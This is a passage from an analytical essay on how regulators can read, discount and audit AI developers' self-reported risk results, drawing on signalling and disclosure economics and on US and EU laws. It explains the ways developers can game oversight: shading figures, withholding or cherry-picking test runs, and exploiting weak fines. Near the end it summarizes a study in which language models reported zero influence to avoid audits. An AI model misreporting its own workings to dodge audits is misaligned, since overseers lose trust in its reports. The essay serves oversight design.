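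A single document can raise both suspicions. CMS quotes a passage from the system card, the technical report that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview. In it, Anthropic warns that keeping catastrophic risks low "could be a major challenge" if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. A reader wary of hype may think this exaggerates the danger to come, while one wary of concealment may notice that it implies the risk is low now.

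By autumn the distrust extended to the whole industry. In September four leading American AI companies endorsed a possible pause in development after a series of hacking incidents, and Amodei published proposals for regulation. Olson (2026) found in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people trusted them. Investors expected Anthropic to seek $100 billion in a stock offering that would value it at $2 trillion. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Another investor, Gavin Baker, was sure that Amodei was sincere but said the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long term.

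ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported objections from two directions. Sacks dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of existential threats distracted from present dangers, such as military uses of AI. If she is right, the companies were playing down some risks by emphasizing another. OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is harder to dismiss than an essay because it is expensive even if nobody believes the reasons for it.

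### Reports with an unknown motive

In the earlier models, an overseer might not know whether a developer had skewed its reports, but it knew which direction any skew would take. Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) dropped that assumption. In their model, a manager reports a company's earnings to investors who don't know whether the manager wants to push the share price up or down. In *Reporting Bias*, Nguyen (2015) sets out the algebra, which needs few changes to fit risk reports.

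As before, each point of acted-on risk is worth x to the developer, but now x may be positive (the company gains from seeming dangerous) or negative, and only the company knows it. The best misreport is still:

m − θ = xw/c

An overseer who knew the developer's lean, x, could subtract xw/c from the report and recover the truth. Without knowing x, it can subtract only the average distortion. Suppose x/c is equally likely to be +10 or −10, and the overseer gives reports full weight (w = 1). Every figure it acts on is then either 10 points too high or 10 points too low. The average distortion is zero, so subtracting a fixed amount from every report does not help.

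The overseer can do better by cutting the weight. Reports differ from one another partly because true risks differ and partly because motives do. If motives are unrelated to true risk, the best weight is the share of the variation that comes from true risk:

w = Var(θ) / (Var(θ) + w²Var(x/c))

Var stands for variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The weight appears on both sides because a lower weight gives developers less reason to shade. If both variances equal 1, the equation becomes w(1 + w²) = 1, or:

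w³ + w − 1 = 0

The solution is about 0.68. An overseer who starts with full trust and keeps correcting the weight it gives to reports would overshoot this value. It would cut the weight from 1 to 0.5, find that reports had become more accurate, raise the weight to 0.8, cut it again to 0.61, and so on in shrinking steps.

Suppose that risk is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, that true risk averages 50, and that true risk and x/c each have a standard deviation of 10 points. Their variances are then equal, so the weight is again 0.68. If developers' motives cancel out on average, the overseer acts as if the risk were about 64 when a company reports 70, and about 36 when it reports 30.

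If developers mostly want to look safe, the overseer also needs to add a fixed amount to each report before applying the weight. With an average x/c of −4, developers understate risk by 2.7 points on average, so the overseer adds 2.7. It would add 4 if it knew that x/c was −4 for every developer. Fischer and Verrecchia find that the weight and the correction for average bias both shrink as motives become more uncertain.

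Raising the lying cost helps the overseer more here than when it knows the developer's lean. An overseer that knows the lean can recover the truth at any lying cost above zero, provided there is room on the scale, whereas some error always remains when the developer's motives are unknown. In this example, doubling the lying cost c raises the weight from 0.68 to 0.85 and cuts the overseer's typical error from 5.6 points to 3.9.

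Developers may not welcome that change. A company would be better off unable to shade its reports if everyone knew which way it leaned, but Fischer and Verrecchia show that a company with unpredictable motives can gain, on average, from being able to shade them. This happens when the standard deviation of x is larger than the absolute value of its average. The overseer then corrects for only part of the distortion, and the company can shade in whichever direction suits it at the time. By this reasoning, a developer that wants to look formidable with one model and harmless with the next has a reason to oppose standard testing methods.

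### Discounting more than the evidence justifies

A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the reports that developers write in response to it. But an overseer who can commit to a weight in advance does better with a lower one. Frankel and Kartik (2019) prove this in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* for a general version of the problem, which covers websites that game search rankings and borrowers who manage their credit scores.

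If motives are unrelated to true risk and both variances are 1, the overseer's expected squared error is:

(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences in risk. The second is the error from the shading that gets through. The total is smallest when:

2w³ + w − 1 = 0

The solution is about 0.59, and the expected squared error falls from about 0.32 at the equilibrium weight to 0.29.

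Lowering the weight slightly below 0.68 adds very little error for the existing reports, because 0.68 is the best weight for them and error changes slowly near its minimum. But the lower weight also makes every developer shade less, which improves the reports. At a weight of 0.59, an overseer who made the best possible use of the resulting reports would have an error of 0.26. Keeping the weight at 0.59 instead adds about 0.03, and the total is still below 0.32.

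The table gives the overseer's typical error, in points, when true risk has a standard deviation of 10. With no reports, that error would be 10.

| Standard deviation of x/c | Error at full weight | Equilibrium weight | Error | Weight fixed in advance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5.0 | 0.85 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 3.8 |
| 10 points | 10.0 | 0.68 | 5.6 | 0.59 | 5.4 |
| 20 points | 20.0 | 0.50 | 7.1 | 0.42 | 6.8 |

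Most of the benefit comes from discounting the reports at all. When developers' motives vary as much as true risk does, trusting the reports fully is no better than ignoring them, and when motives vary more, it is much worse. Once the overseer discounts the reports, committing to the lower weight gains only a few more tenths of a point.

Even that gain is hard to keep. Once developers have responded to a weight of 0.59, the best weight to put on their reports is about 0.74, and an official will be tempted to use it. If developers expect this, they shade their reports more, and both sides drift back to 0.68. The overseer therefore needs a way to commit to 0.59, such as a published rule. Investors who read the same reports can't make that commitment, because an investor who deliberately underused good information would lose money to competitors who didn't.

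Sometimes the overseer should magnify the differences between reports, using a weight above 1, instead of discounting them. Suppose the companies with the most dangerous models are also the keenest to look safe. Their reports then understate risk the most, so reports lie closer together than the true risks do. In Frankel and Kartik's formulas, if the correlation between true risk and x/c is −0.8 and x/c varies a fifth as much as true risk, the equilibrium weight is about 1.2 and the best weight to fix in advance is about 1.14. The rule that an overseer should commit to a lower weight than the equilibrium one therefore still holds.

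### Credibility that a developer can build and spend

An overseer who reads reports from the same developer for years can learn about its motives. In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), people become credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, and they sometimes benefit from exploiting that credibility to deceive. A developer could report accurately on several ordinary models, gain the overseer's trust, and then understate the risk of the model that matters most to its business.

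A record of accurate reports is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks, because a dishonest developer may wait to lie until it has more to gain. Suppose an overseer initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. If a dishonest developer would lie in half of its reports, three accurate reports in a row raise the probability that this one is honest to 89%. If a dishonest developer would wait until it had more to gain, the same three reports are equally likely from either kind of developer, and the probability stays at 50%.

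In Sobel's model, the honest party tells the truth. But Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, finds that an honest adviser, who wants exactly what the decision maker wants, may lie to avoid resembling a dishonest one. The honest adviser cares about its reputation only because it wants the decision maker to listen to it in the future.

To apply the model to a risk report, suppose an AI system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. The developer's tests give the right answer three times out of four, and the developer then either warns or reassures the overseer. The overseer thinks the developer is equally likely to be honest or a hype merchant, which issues a warning whatever its tests show. The overseer then updates its trust as follows.

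| Report | Truth that later emerges | Chance that the developer is honest |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 50% |
| Reassurance | Either | 100% |
| Warning | Model is dangerous | 43% |
| Warning | Model is safe | 20% |
| Warning | Nobody finds out | 33% |

An honest developer loses some trust even when its warning is correct. An honest developer with a dangerous model warns three times out of four, while a hype merchant always warns, so a warning makes the overseer think the developer is more likely to be a hype merchant. This loss of trust also weakens the developer's future warnings. If the overseer were certain that the developer was honest, it would put the chance of danger at 75% after a warning. If it thought the developer was equally likely to be honest or a hype merchant, it would put the chance at only 58%.

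An honest developer whose tests show danger must therefore weigh today's decision against its influence on later ones. If a hype merchant cares equally about both decisions, Morris's formulas imply that the honest developer tells the truth unless the later decision matters to it about 12 times as much as the current one. Above that threshold it suppresses some of its warnings, and if the later decision matters enough, reports convey nothing. A company that expects to file reports for many years might reach the threshold over a minor finding. Concern for reputation is thus most damaging to routine reports, where each decision matters little compared with all the later ones.

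Morris's argument also works in reverse. If officials suspect a developer of hiding danger, they will expect a dishonest company to offer reassurance. An honest developer with a safe model then loses trust by accurately reporting that it is safe, even if no accident ever follows, so it may overstate the risk to avoid seeming dishonest. In the months after the government took Fable 5 offline, officials worried about cyberattacks could have given a developer in Washington a reason to overstate risk, and those who complained of scare tactics could have given it a reason to understate risk.

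The AI Security Institute confirmed much of what Anthropic had reported about Mythos, and Sobel's and Morris's theories seem to differ on what Anthropic gained from this. Accurate information builds credibility in Sobel's theory, but an accurate warning can reduce it in Morris's, because the two make different assumptions about dishonest advisers. Morris explains that Sobel's dishonest adviser wants the decision maker to get the answer wrong, so being right is evidence of honesty. Morris's own dishonest adviser wants a high figure regardless of the truth, so asking for one is suspicious even when it is correct. Sacks's reference to a "history of scare tactics" fits Morris's theory, because Sacks was counting warnings without considering how many were right. His remark could also be explained more simply by his opposition to the regulation Anthropic wanted.

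An experiment supports Morris's main prediction. In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, Chung and Harbaugh had experts recommend one of two actions to a decision maker, who could also reject both, in which case the expert earned nothing. When decision makers didn't know whether the expert earned more from one of the actions, biased experts lied more. Unbiased experts responded by recommending the action a biased expert wouldn't favor, even when it was worse, because the decision maker was more likely to accept it. Decision makers didn't seem to discount these recommendations enough, perhaps because they were looking for bias in the suspicious advice and didn't notice it in advice that sounded disinterested.

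In the same experiment, Chung and Harbaugh found less lying when decision makers knew the expert's incentives. This complicates the case against disclosure from the coin-jar studies, in which advisers exaggerated more after revealing their conflicts of interest. Chung and Harbaugh's decision makers discounted biased advice slightly more than they needed to, whereas those receiving advice in the coin-jar studies discounted it too little. Disclosing a developer's motives may therefore help only if the overseer will use the information.

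The direction of these distortions is also uncertain. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) shows that concern for reputation can sometimes lead an unbiased expert to deliberately take the position that invites suspicion. An overseer who knows which motive people suspect therefore can't assume that honest developers will lean the other way.

Overseers of AI companies often suspect hype and concealment at once. Morris considers an adviser who might be biased in either direction. If the adviser can send only two messages, an unbiased adviser still reports honestly, because neither message is more suspicious than the other. With a finer scale, messages cluster in the middle, because either extreme suggests that the adviser is biased. Honest developers would then describe many models as posing a moderate risk, and the overseer would have trouble picking out the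 few that are very dangerous.

Cutting the weight makes this clustering worse. Suppose an honest developer believes a model's risk is 80 but reports 70 to avoid sounding alarmist. An overseer who expects 50 and gives the report a weight of 0.68 acts on about 64. Both have moved the figure toward the middle, and neither can see how far the other has moved it. Fischer and Verrecchia's model leaves this out because its managers care only about the current report.

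Morris's problem arises only when the adviser's information is a matter of judgment. If the adviser could later prove what it had seen, concern for its reputation would encourage it to tell the truth, because the decision maker could check the report instead of guessing at the motive behind it. Anthropic's claim that Mythos could break into networks could be checked this way, and the AI Security Institute tested it within days. But the claim that the model was too dangerous to release depended on things no hacking exercise can measure: how many attackers would use it, how quickly companies would repair their software and how much risk the public should bear.

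## Withholding and selecting results instead of misstating them

A developer that expects officials to check its claims can make only true ones and still choose which results to report. It can leave a worrying test out of its published summary, or run a test several times and report the most reassuring result. Everything in the report is then true, so a penalty for false statements has little effect. California's SB 53 also bans misleading statements, but an official who doesn't know about a missing test can't show that leaving it out was misleading.

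### Why silence can give a developer away

Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60 or 80, and the developer has run a test that shows which. The developer can either publish the result with proof or say nothing, but it can't publish a false result. It wants the risk figure the regulator acts on to be as low as possible.

If the overseer assumes that a silent developer is average, it acts on an estimate of 50 whenever a developer doesn't publish. Developers at 20 and 40 then look better if they publish. Once they do, only the developers at 60 and 80 are silent, so the overseer should raise its estimate for silent developers to 70. The developer at 60 is then better off publishing too. Only the developer at 80 is still silent, so the overseer can infer its result.

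Economists call this process unraveling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure About Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) worked it out independently. Milgrom describes a salesman or regulated firm that can conceal any data or be as vague as it likes, but can't say anything false. The reader's best policy is extreme skepticism, assuming that anything missing is very unfavorable. If a developer writes only that its risk is "60 or lower", a skeptical overseer acts on 60, so the developer's best reply is to disclose everything.

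The overseer does much better here than with cheap talk, which conveys broad categories at best. It needs to know the direction of the developer's bias, but not the size of that bias or how much the developer would lose by lying. If some developers want to look dangerous, silence might mean that a test found nothing impressive, and the overseer can't tell whether to read it as 80 or as 20.

### Why developers stay silent anyway

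Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) give two conditions for unraveling: everyone knows the company has the information, and disclosing it costs nothing. Either condition may fail for AI developers.

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed what happens without the first condition. Suppose one developer in five has no result, perhaps because it never ran the test, and can't prove that it has none. Developers at 20, 40 and 60 publish as before. Half of the silent developers now have no result, with an average risk of 50, and the other half are at 80, so the overseer's best estimate of a silent developer's risk is 65. Silence therefore makes a developer at 80 look 15 points safer than it is, while those with no result look 15 points riskier than they are on average.

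| Developers with no result | Developers that gain by hiding one | Acted-on risk after silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80 |
| 20% | Those at 80 | 65 |
| 50% | Those at 60 and 80 | 57 |
| 80% | Those at 60 and 80 | 52 |

The less often developers test for a danger, the easier it is to hide a bad result. This is a problem for AI because fewer companies know how to test for newer dangers.

Publishing also takes staff time, may help competitors or attackers, and can supply evidence for a lawsuit. Suppose every developer has a result, and publishing it is as bad for the developer as 15 extra points of acted-on risk. If the overseer reads silence as 80, the developer at 60 publishes, because doing so lowers its acted-on risk by 20 points. If the overseer expects that developer to stay silent, it reads silence as 70, so publishing would lower the acted-on risk by only 10 points and the developer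 stays silent. Both outcomes are equilibria, and which one occurs depends partly on how the overseer reads silence.

An overseer that treats disclosed results more harshly than omitted ones will get less disclosure, because a mark-up on published results acts as a penalty for publishing. In the case where 20% of developers have no result, suppose a suspicious overseer adds 10 points to every published figure. A developer that publishes a risk of 60 is now treated as if its risk were 70, so it prefers to say nothing. The share of developers that say nothing rises from 40% to 60%, and the overseer's risk estimate for them falls from 65 to 63. The overseer loses information and gains nothing, since the published figures were already accurate.

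Those with the best results sometimes withhold them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites research finding that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings also don't disclose them, while those with slightly lower ratings do so to stand out from worse ones. An overseer who responded to silence with extreme skepticism would mistake the top schools for the worst. The post's title suggests that some also stay silent because they are unsure what the audience wants. A high score on a hacking test may attract customers but alarm officials, so a developer may prefer not to publish it even if it doesn't want to deceive anyone.

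### How people read silence and partial labels

Unraveling also requires skeptical readers. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

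With the four risk levels, an overseer who makes this mistake might keep reading silence as a risk of 50. Developers at 60 and 80 would then stay silent, and the overseer would underestimate their risk by 20 points on average. The finding about feedback is more encouraging than that of Cai and Wang, who found that receivers didn't improve with practice. But if a company doesn't publish a test, officials may never find out what it showed, or whether the company ran it. An article on VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

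Readers can do quite well with a label that is true but incomplete. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau et al., 2026) had 330 people make 30 decisions each, ten per task, such as whether a hotel review was fake or a skin image showed cancer. They could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Every good system had a high accuracy score, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had hidden flaws in their data. Some participants saw the accuracy scores, while others saw no information about the systems. Each correct answer earned 30 coins.

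| Bad systems in the pool | Bad systems among those with high scores | Gain from seeing scores, in coins per task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 1 of 8 | 36 |
| 6 of 10 | 2 of 6 | 24 |
| 9 of 10 | 3 of 4 | 8 (could be chance) |

The scores didn't change how often people delegated, but they led people to choose bad systems less often. In the easiest market, this added about one correct answer in ten. The benefit shrank as bad systems became more common, partly because a high score was then weaker evidence of a good system. Erlei and colleagues also report that participants in the worst market chose bad systems 55 percentage points too often. That figure can't be right if the comparison is with perfect use of the scores, because someone who always picked a high-scoring system would still get a bad one 75% of the time, so the excess could be at most 25 points.

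Another group faced the worst market but also saw the data quality, so they could identify the good system with certainty. They still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. Full information helped them, but they lost a good deal by relying on their own judgment.

The experiment tests only how readers behave, because the researchers, rather than sellers, decided what each label would show. They hid data quality for every system, so readers could infer nothing about a particular system from the omission. In a real market, the seller of a good system could publish its data quality, and buyers could become suspicious of sellers that didn't.

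### Reporting the best of several tests

Developers can also choose which results to publish. Two runs of the same test on the same AI model rarely give identical results, because the model's answers vary and testers change their prompts. In one version of Milgrom's model, the salesman reports the data most favorable to his case and withholds the rest. A developer can do the same by running a test several times and publishing only the lowest risk figure.

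Suppose each run gives the true risk plus a random error that averages zero and follows a normal distribution. The expected report is then:

E[m] = θ − σ·e(k)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error in one run, and e(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of e(k) is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. With σ = 10, a developer that publishes the lower of two results understates its risk by 5.6 points on average, without writing anything false.

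Now suppose the overseer suspects that developers run three tests, and so adds 8.5 points to every report.

| Runs | Lowest result minus true risk | Acted-on risk minus true risk, with a mark-up of 8.5 | Typical error if the overseer averages all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +8.5 | 10 |
| 2 | −5.6 | +2.9 | 7.1 |
| 3 | −8.5 | 0 | 5.8 |
| 5 | −11.6 | −3.1 | 4.5 |
| 10 | −15.4 | −6.9 | 3.2 |
| 20 | −18.7 | −10.2 | 2.2 |

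The mark-up is correct only for a developer that runs exactly three tests. A developer that runs one test and reports it honestly looks 8.5 points too dangerous. Even a developer that wants the overseer to know the truth therefore has to run three tests and publish the lowest result.

The mark-up also doesn't discourage further runs, since each one lowers the acted-on risk by as much as it would without the mark-up. Only the cost of testing limits them. Suppose a run is worth making if it lowers the expected figure by at least one point. The developer then makes six runs and understates its risk by 12.7 points. If the cost of testing halves, it makes ten runs and understates its risk by 15.4 points. An overseer that keeps its old mark-up will then mistake the effect of cheaper testing for an improvement in model safety.

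The overseer can instead require developers to log every run before they know the result, and to report all of them. It can then use the average result, since extra runs make the average more accurate but don't tend to lower it. For some dangers, the overseer may care more about the highest result, which the log also includes, because a single success can show that a model is able to do something harmful.

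A log would help even if it listed the runs without their results. Milgrom's argument for full disclosure depends on the reader being able to tell that something is missing. If the log shows ten runs and the developer publishes one, the overseer can assume the other nine were worse, which gives the developer a reason to publish them.

A logging rule is weakest in defining what counts as a run. A developer could experiment informally on an earlier version of the model, find which setup gives the lowest score, and log only the official test. The rule would have to cover these trials too, and some would be hard to distinguish from ordinary engineering.

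### What AI companies leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their flagship models. Twelve published evaluations of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Three published tests of how well their safeguards worked, and only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat its risk evaluation.

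One would expect this of companies that choose what to publish. Wan and colleagues point out that capability results help sell a model, whereas risk results could increase a company's liability. But the count doesn't show that the other nine hid bad news. A company could fall short because it ran no tests, withheld the results or published them late. As in Dye's model, outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has no results or is withholding them. The scores also predate SB 53's reporting duties, which began in January 2026.

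The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, although this partly reflects tougher questions, 55 of which were new. The index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and all five finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an especially low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one, whereas a complete unraveling would push them all toward the top.

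Silence is even more common among large companies in general. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgment of 24 AI risks. They found that 32% of the top 100 acknowledged none, and they estimated that 62% of the top 1,000 did the same. Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals or values.

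Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that experts considered most severe than other risks. No company in the top 100 mentioned companies or states racing to build AI at the expense of safety, which experts rated among the five worst risks. This silence may be strategic, but a company may also manage a risk without writing about it, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, and experts may have misjudged which risks are severe. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed. An acknowledgment is much less informative than a test result, since a company can easily write that AI might discriminate.

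Even a document that looks complete can leave out useful information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Almost all had a model card, a short document describing the model, and 75% of the models had safety-specific fields. But many safety sections offered only general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may produce harmful content, without explaining how anyone had tested it or what had gone wrong. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how thoroughly developers documented these matters. Users apparently don't avoid developers who disclose less, so those developers have little commercial reason to disclose more.

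### When to penalize silence

An overseer can make up for the missing market pressure by announcing in advance that it will assume a high risk figure, such as 80, whenever a required result is missing. This works better than a discount when the overseer can specify the result it expects and verify it. If the result is a matter of judgment, a developer can always supply a reassuring one, so the rule will produce more reports without making them more informative. The overseer then has to go back to adjusting what developers say.

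The penalty can also make the overseer's estimates less accurate. In the example where 20% of developers have no result, treating silence as a risk score of 80 instead of 65 raises the overseer's typical error across all developers from 14 points to 17, because it badly overestimates the risk of those with nothing to report. The penalty improves decisions only if at least about a third of these developers respond by running the test and publishing what they find. It therefore suits tests that any competent developer could run, and does harm where nobody yet has a good test.

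There is some evidence that disclosure rules change behavior. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that British listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them report them. But emissions are much easier to measure than the risk of an AI model.

A direct question can separate developers with no result from those hiding one. The transparency index gives a company credit for stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the organization that has it. A regulator could likewise ask each developer whether it has run a particular test, and how many times. A developer hiding a result would then have to either reveal that it exists or make a false statement, which laws such as SB 53 already punish.

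Some developers have good reasons for secrecy, since a test report might describe a working way around a model's safeguards or an unrepaired software flaw. Suppose such a developer has a model with a true risk of 20. If the developer withholds the report, the overseer acts as if the risk were 80 and may impose unwarranted restrictions. If the developer publishes the report to avoid those restrictions, it may help attackers and make the model more dangerous than the test showed.

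Developers may also cite security when they prefer not to answer. Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed how they protect their models from theft. They included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason to withhold other information. Wan and colleagues believe that disclosure at this level of detail does little or no harm to security. A developer can often report how often a test succeeded without explaining how to repeat it.

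When results remain too sensitive to publish, the overseer can accept them in confidence, as California already does with SB 53's quarterly summaries, and apply the penalty only to developers that withhold them from the overseer too. Developers then no longer have to choose between helping attackers and looking dangerous. However, customers, investors and independent researchers still cannot see the results and have to trust officials to interpret them correctly.

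## Audits and penalties

An overseer that receives a test result in confidence still has to decide whether to believe it. It can audit the report against evidence such as test logs, internal emails or a fresh run of the test, instead of adjusting the reported figure. Audits are the main way an overseer can raise the lying cost c, which the earlier calculations took as given.

Suppose an audit exposes a false report with probability p, and the fine for a misreport of L points is ½fL², where f sets how steeply the fine rises. The expected fine is ½pfL², so audits add pf to c, which already reflects conscience and reputation. With f = 20, an overseer that catches one false report in 20 adds 1 to c. Doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the fine.

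A flat fine either stops a lie altogether or leaves it at full size. Understating the risk by 4 points is worth 8 to a developer with a lean of −4, a trusting overseer and no other lying cost. The developer still understates by the full 4 points if the expected fine is 5, but tells the truth if it is 9.

### When a false report pays

Let G be what the developer gains from a false report and F the fine if officials detect it. A developer that keeps the gain even when caught expects to make G − pF by lying, so the truth pays if:

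pF ≥ G

If a caught developer also forfeits the gain, the truth pays if:

p(F + G) ≥ G

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) lists the violations, including prohibited statements, missing documents and unreported incidents. Suppose a false report is worth $50 million to a developer, perhaps because it keeps a profitable model on sale. The fine for a first violation would not deter this lie on its own, since the developer would lose at most $1 million even if detection were certain. If the developer also forfeited the whole gain, officials would have to detect about 98% of such lies to deter them.

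Legislators originally set the maximums ten times higher. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment cut them from $10 million and $30 million, which brought them closer to the maximum of $1 million per violation in California's SB 53. The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to its requests for information.

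| Law | Maximum fine | Detection needed if the developer keeps a $50 million gain | Detection needed if it forfeits the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation | $1 million | Impossible | 98% |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | Impossible | 94% |
| New York before the amendment, first violation | $10 million | Impossible | 83% |
| New York before the amendment, later violation | $30 million | Impossible | 63% |
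| California, each violation | $1 million | Impossible | 98% |
| EU, for a company with a turnover of $10 billion | $300 million | 17% | 14% |

Illinois can fine a large developer for false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and for failing to obtain a required audit, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The $50 million gain is hypothetical. Nobody has measured what an AI company gains from a false risk report, and many false statements are probably worth much less. If the gain were $500,000, New York's fine would be enough to deter the false report at a detection rate of 50%. Exposure can also cost a company far more than the fine. If it drove away $100 million of business, a detection rate of about 50% would deter even a false report worth $50 million.

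Forfeiture is difficult because the developer earns money from the model before the lie is discovered. If officials could recover only $48 million of the $50 million, the developer would keep $2 million, so a $1 million fine would not deter the lie even if detection were certain. A government can stop future sales, as the Commerce Department in effect did with Fable 5 for 18 days, but that doesn't recover past revenue.

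### Which reports to audit

Audits take skilled people, so an overseer may not be able to check every report closely. The economist Robert Townsend studied a similar problem in 1979, in a theory known as costly state verification. In his model, a lender can't see how well a borrower's business has done, but can pay to find out. The cheapest arrangement looks like an ordinary loan. The borrower makes a fixed payment, and the lender checks the books only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay, because only that claim would save a dishonest borrower money.

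Kim Border and Joel Sobel extended the idea in 1987 to an authority that can audit at random, such as a tax collector. In their optimal scheme, people who report less wealth pay less but are audited more often, and they receive a rebate if the audit confirms their report. A developer that wants to look safe has a similar incentive to report low risk. The overseer should therefore audit reports of low risk, and could reward a developer when an audit confirms its report, for example with a faster review next time.

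*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) derives an audit policy for many agents, assuming that they choose whichever of their best responses are worst for the auditor. An agent who makes a false claim expects to gain the benefit of that claim minus the audit probability times the penalty. The auditor therefore doesn't need to audit claims whose benefit is below some threshold, and audits each claim above it with a probability just high enough to make a false claim unattractive.

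To apply the formulas to risk reports, suppose an overseer's treatment is worth 1 to a developer that reports high risk, 2 to one that reports medium risk and 3 to one that reports low risk. If a developer caught lying loses 2 more than the benefit it claimed, the penalty is 4 for falsely claiming medium risk and 5 for falsely claiming low risk.

| Claim | Benefit | Penalty if false | Audit probability needed |
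|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Medium risk | 2 | 4 | Just over 25% |
| Low risk | 3 | 5 | Just over 40% |

If a developer with a high-risk model claims low risk, its expected payoff is slightly less than 3 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, the payoff from telling the truth. If the penalties doubled, the overseer could halve the audit probabilities with the same effect. Das and colleagues also show that when audits are expensive, the best policy may allow some lying.

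They assume the penalty is at least as large as the benefit. A fine of $1 million on a $50 million gain does not meet this condition unless the developer also forfeits the gain. Some other laws tie the penalty to the gain. For example, China's export-control authority can fine a company five to ten times its illicit turnover. With a fine of ten times the gain, catching one lie in ten would be enough to make lying unprofitable.

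An overseer with a fixed budget also needs spare capacity. Suppose 100 developers can claim only high or medium risk, with the same benefits and penalties, and half of them have high-risk models. If all are honest, 50 claim medium risk and the overseer needs only 13 audits. But if all 100 claim medium risk, 13 audits catch so few liars that developers still gain by lying. The overseer must be able to carry out more than 25 audits to prevent this, though it will normally use only half that capacity. This matters less for frontier AI, where one agency could audit the few large developers every year.

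### When warnings draw the scrutiny

An overseer may be tempted to audit the developers that report danger instead, because their models seem more urgent. Suppose a low-risk verdict is worth 8 to a developer. A developer caught lying loses that 8 and pays a fine of 8, and every audit costs the developer 1 in staff time and delay, even if its report was true. The table shows what a developer with a dangerous model does under three audit policies. The last column assumes that half of all models are dangerous.

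| Audit policy | Payoff from warning truthfully | Payoff from claiming low risk | What the developer does | Audits per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every warning, no reassurances | −1 | +8 | Lies | 0 |
| 60% of all reports | −0.6 | −2.2 | Warns | 60 |
| Half of reassurances, no warnings | 0 | −0.5 | Warns | 25 |

Auditing every warning also appears to succeed. No developer files a warning, so no audits take place, and officials could conclude that the models are safe.

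In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this effect in a different setting. They asked language models to report, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. An auditor could check a part by replacing it three times and measuring how often the answer changed. The score penalized the squared difference between the report and this frequency.

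If every part is equally likely to be audited, whatever the model reports, the model earns its best expected score by reporting honestly. But if the chance of an audit is proportional to reported influence, the model can avoid audits completely by reporting zero influence. Even an honest report loses points in an audit, because three trials give only a rough estimate. The average loss is 0.083 for a part that changes the answer half the time.

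Zhang and colleagues calculated the best reports for a perfectly strategic agent in 4,000 cases. Under proportional audits, the agent reported 37% of the influences as zero and the rest truthfully. When they kept the audit budget the same but assigned 10% of it without regard to the reports, about 98% of the agent's reports were truthful. A bonus for reporting influences led the agent to invent some.

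Five commercial language models responded in the same way when they saw a table of payoffs, but their response was much weaker when they had to work out the incentives from a description of the rule. An AI company would have more at stake and more time to work out the incentives. It also faces a different penalty, so the 10% figure may not apply to it. An overseer should audit some reassuring reports at random, even when it has to spend most of its time on warnings. Illinois' annual audits will do something similar, because large developers will have to undergo them whatever risk they report.

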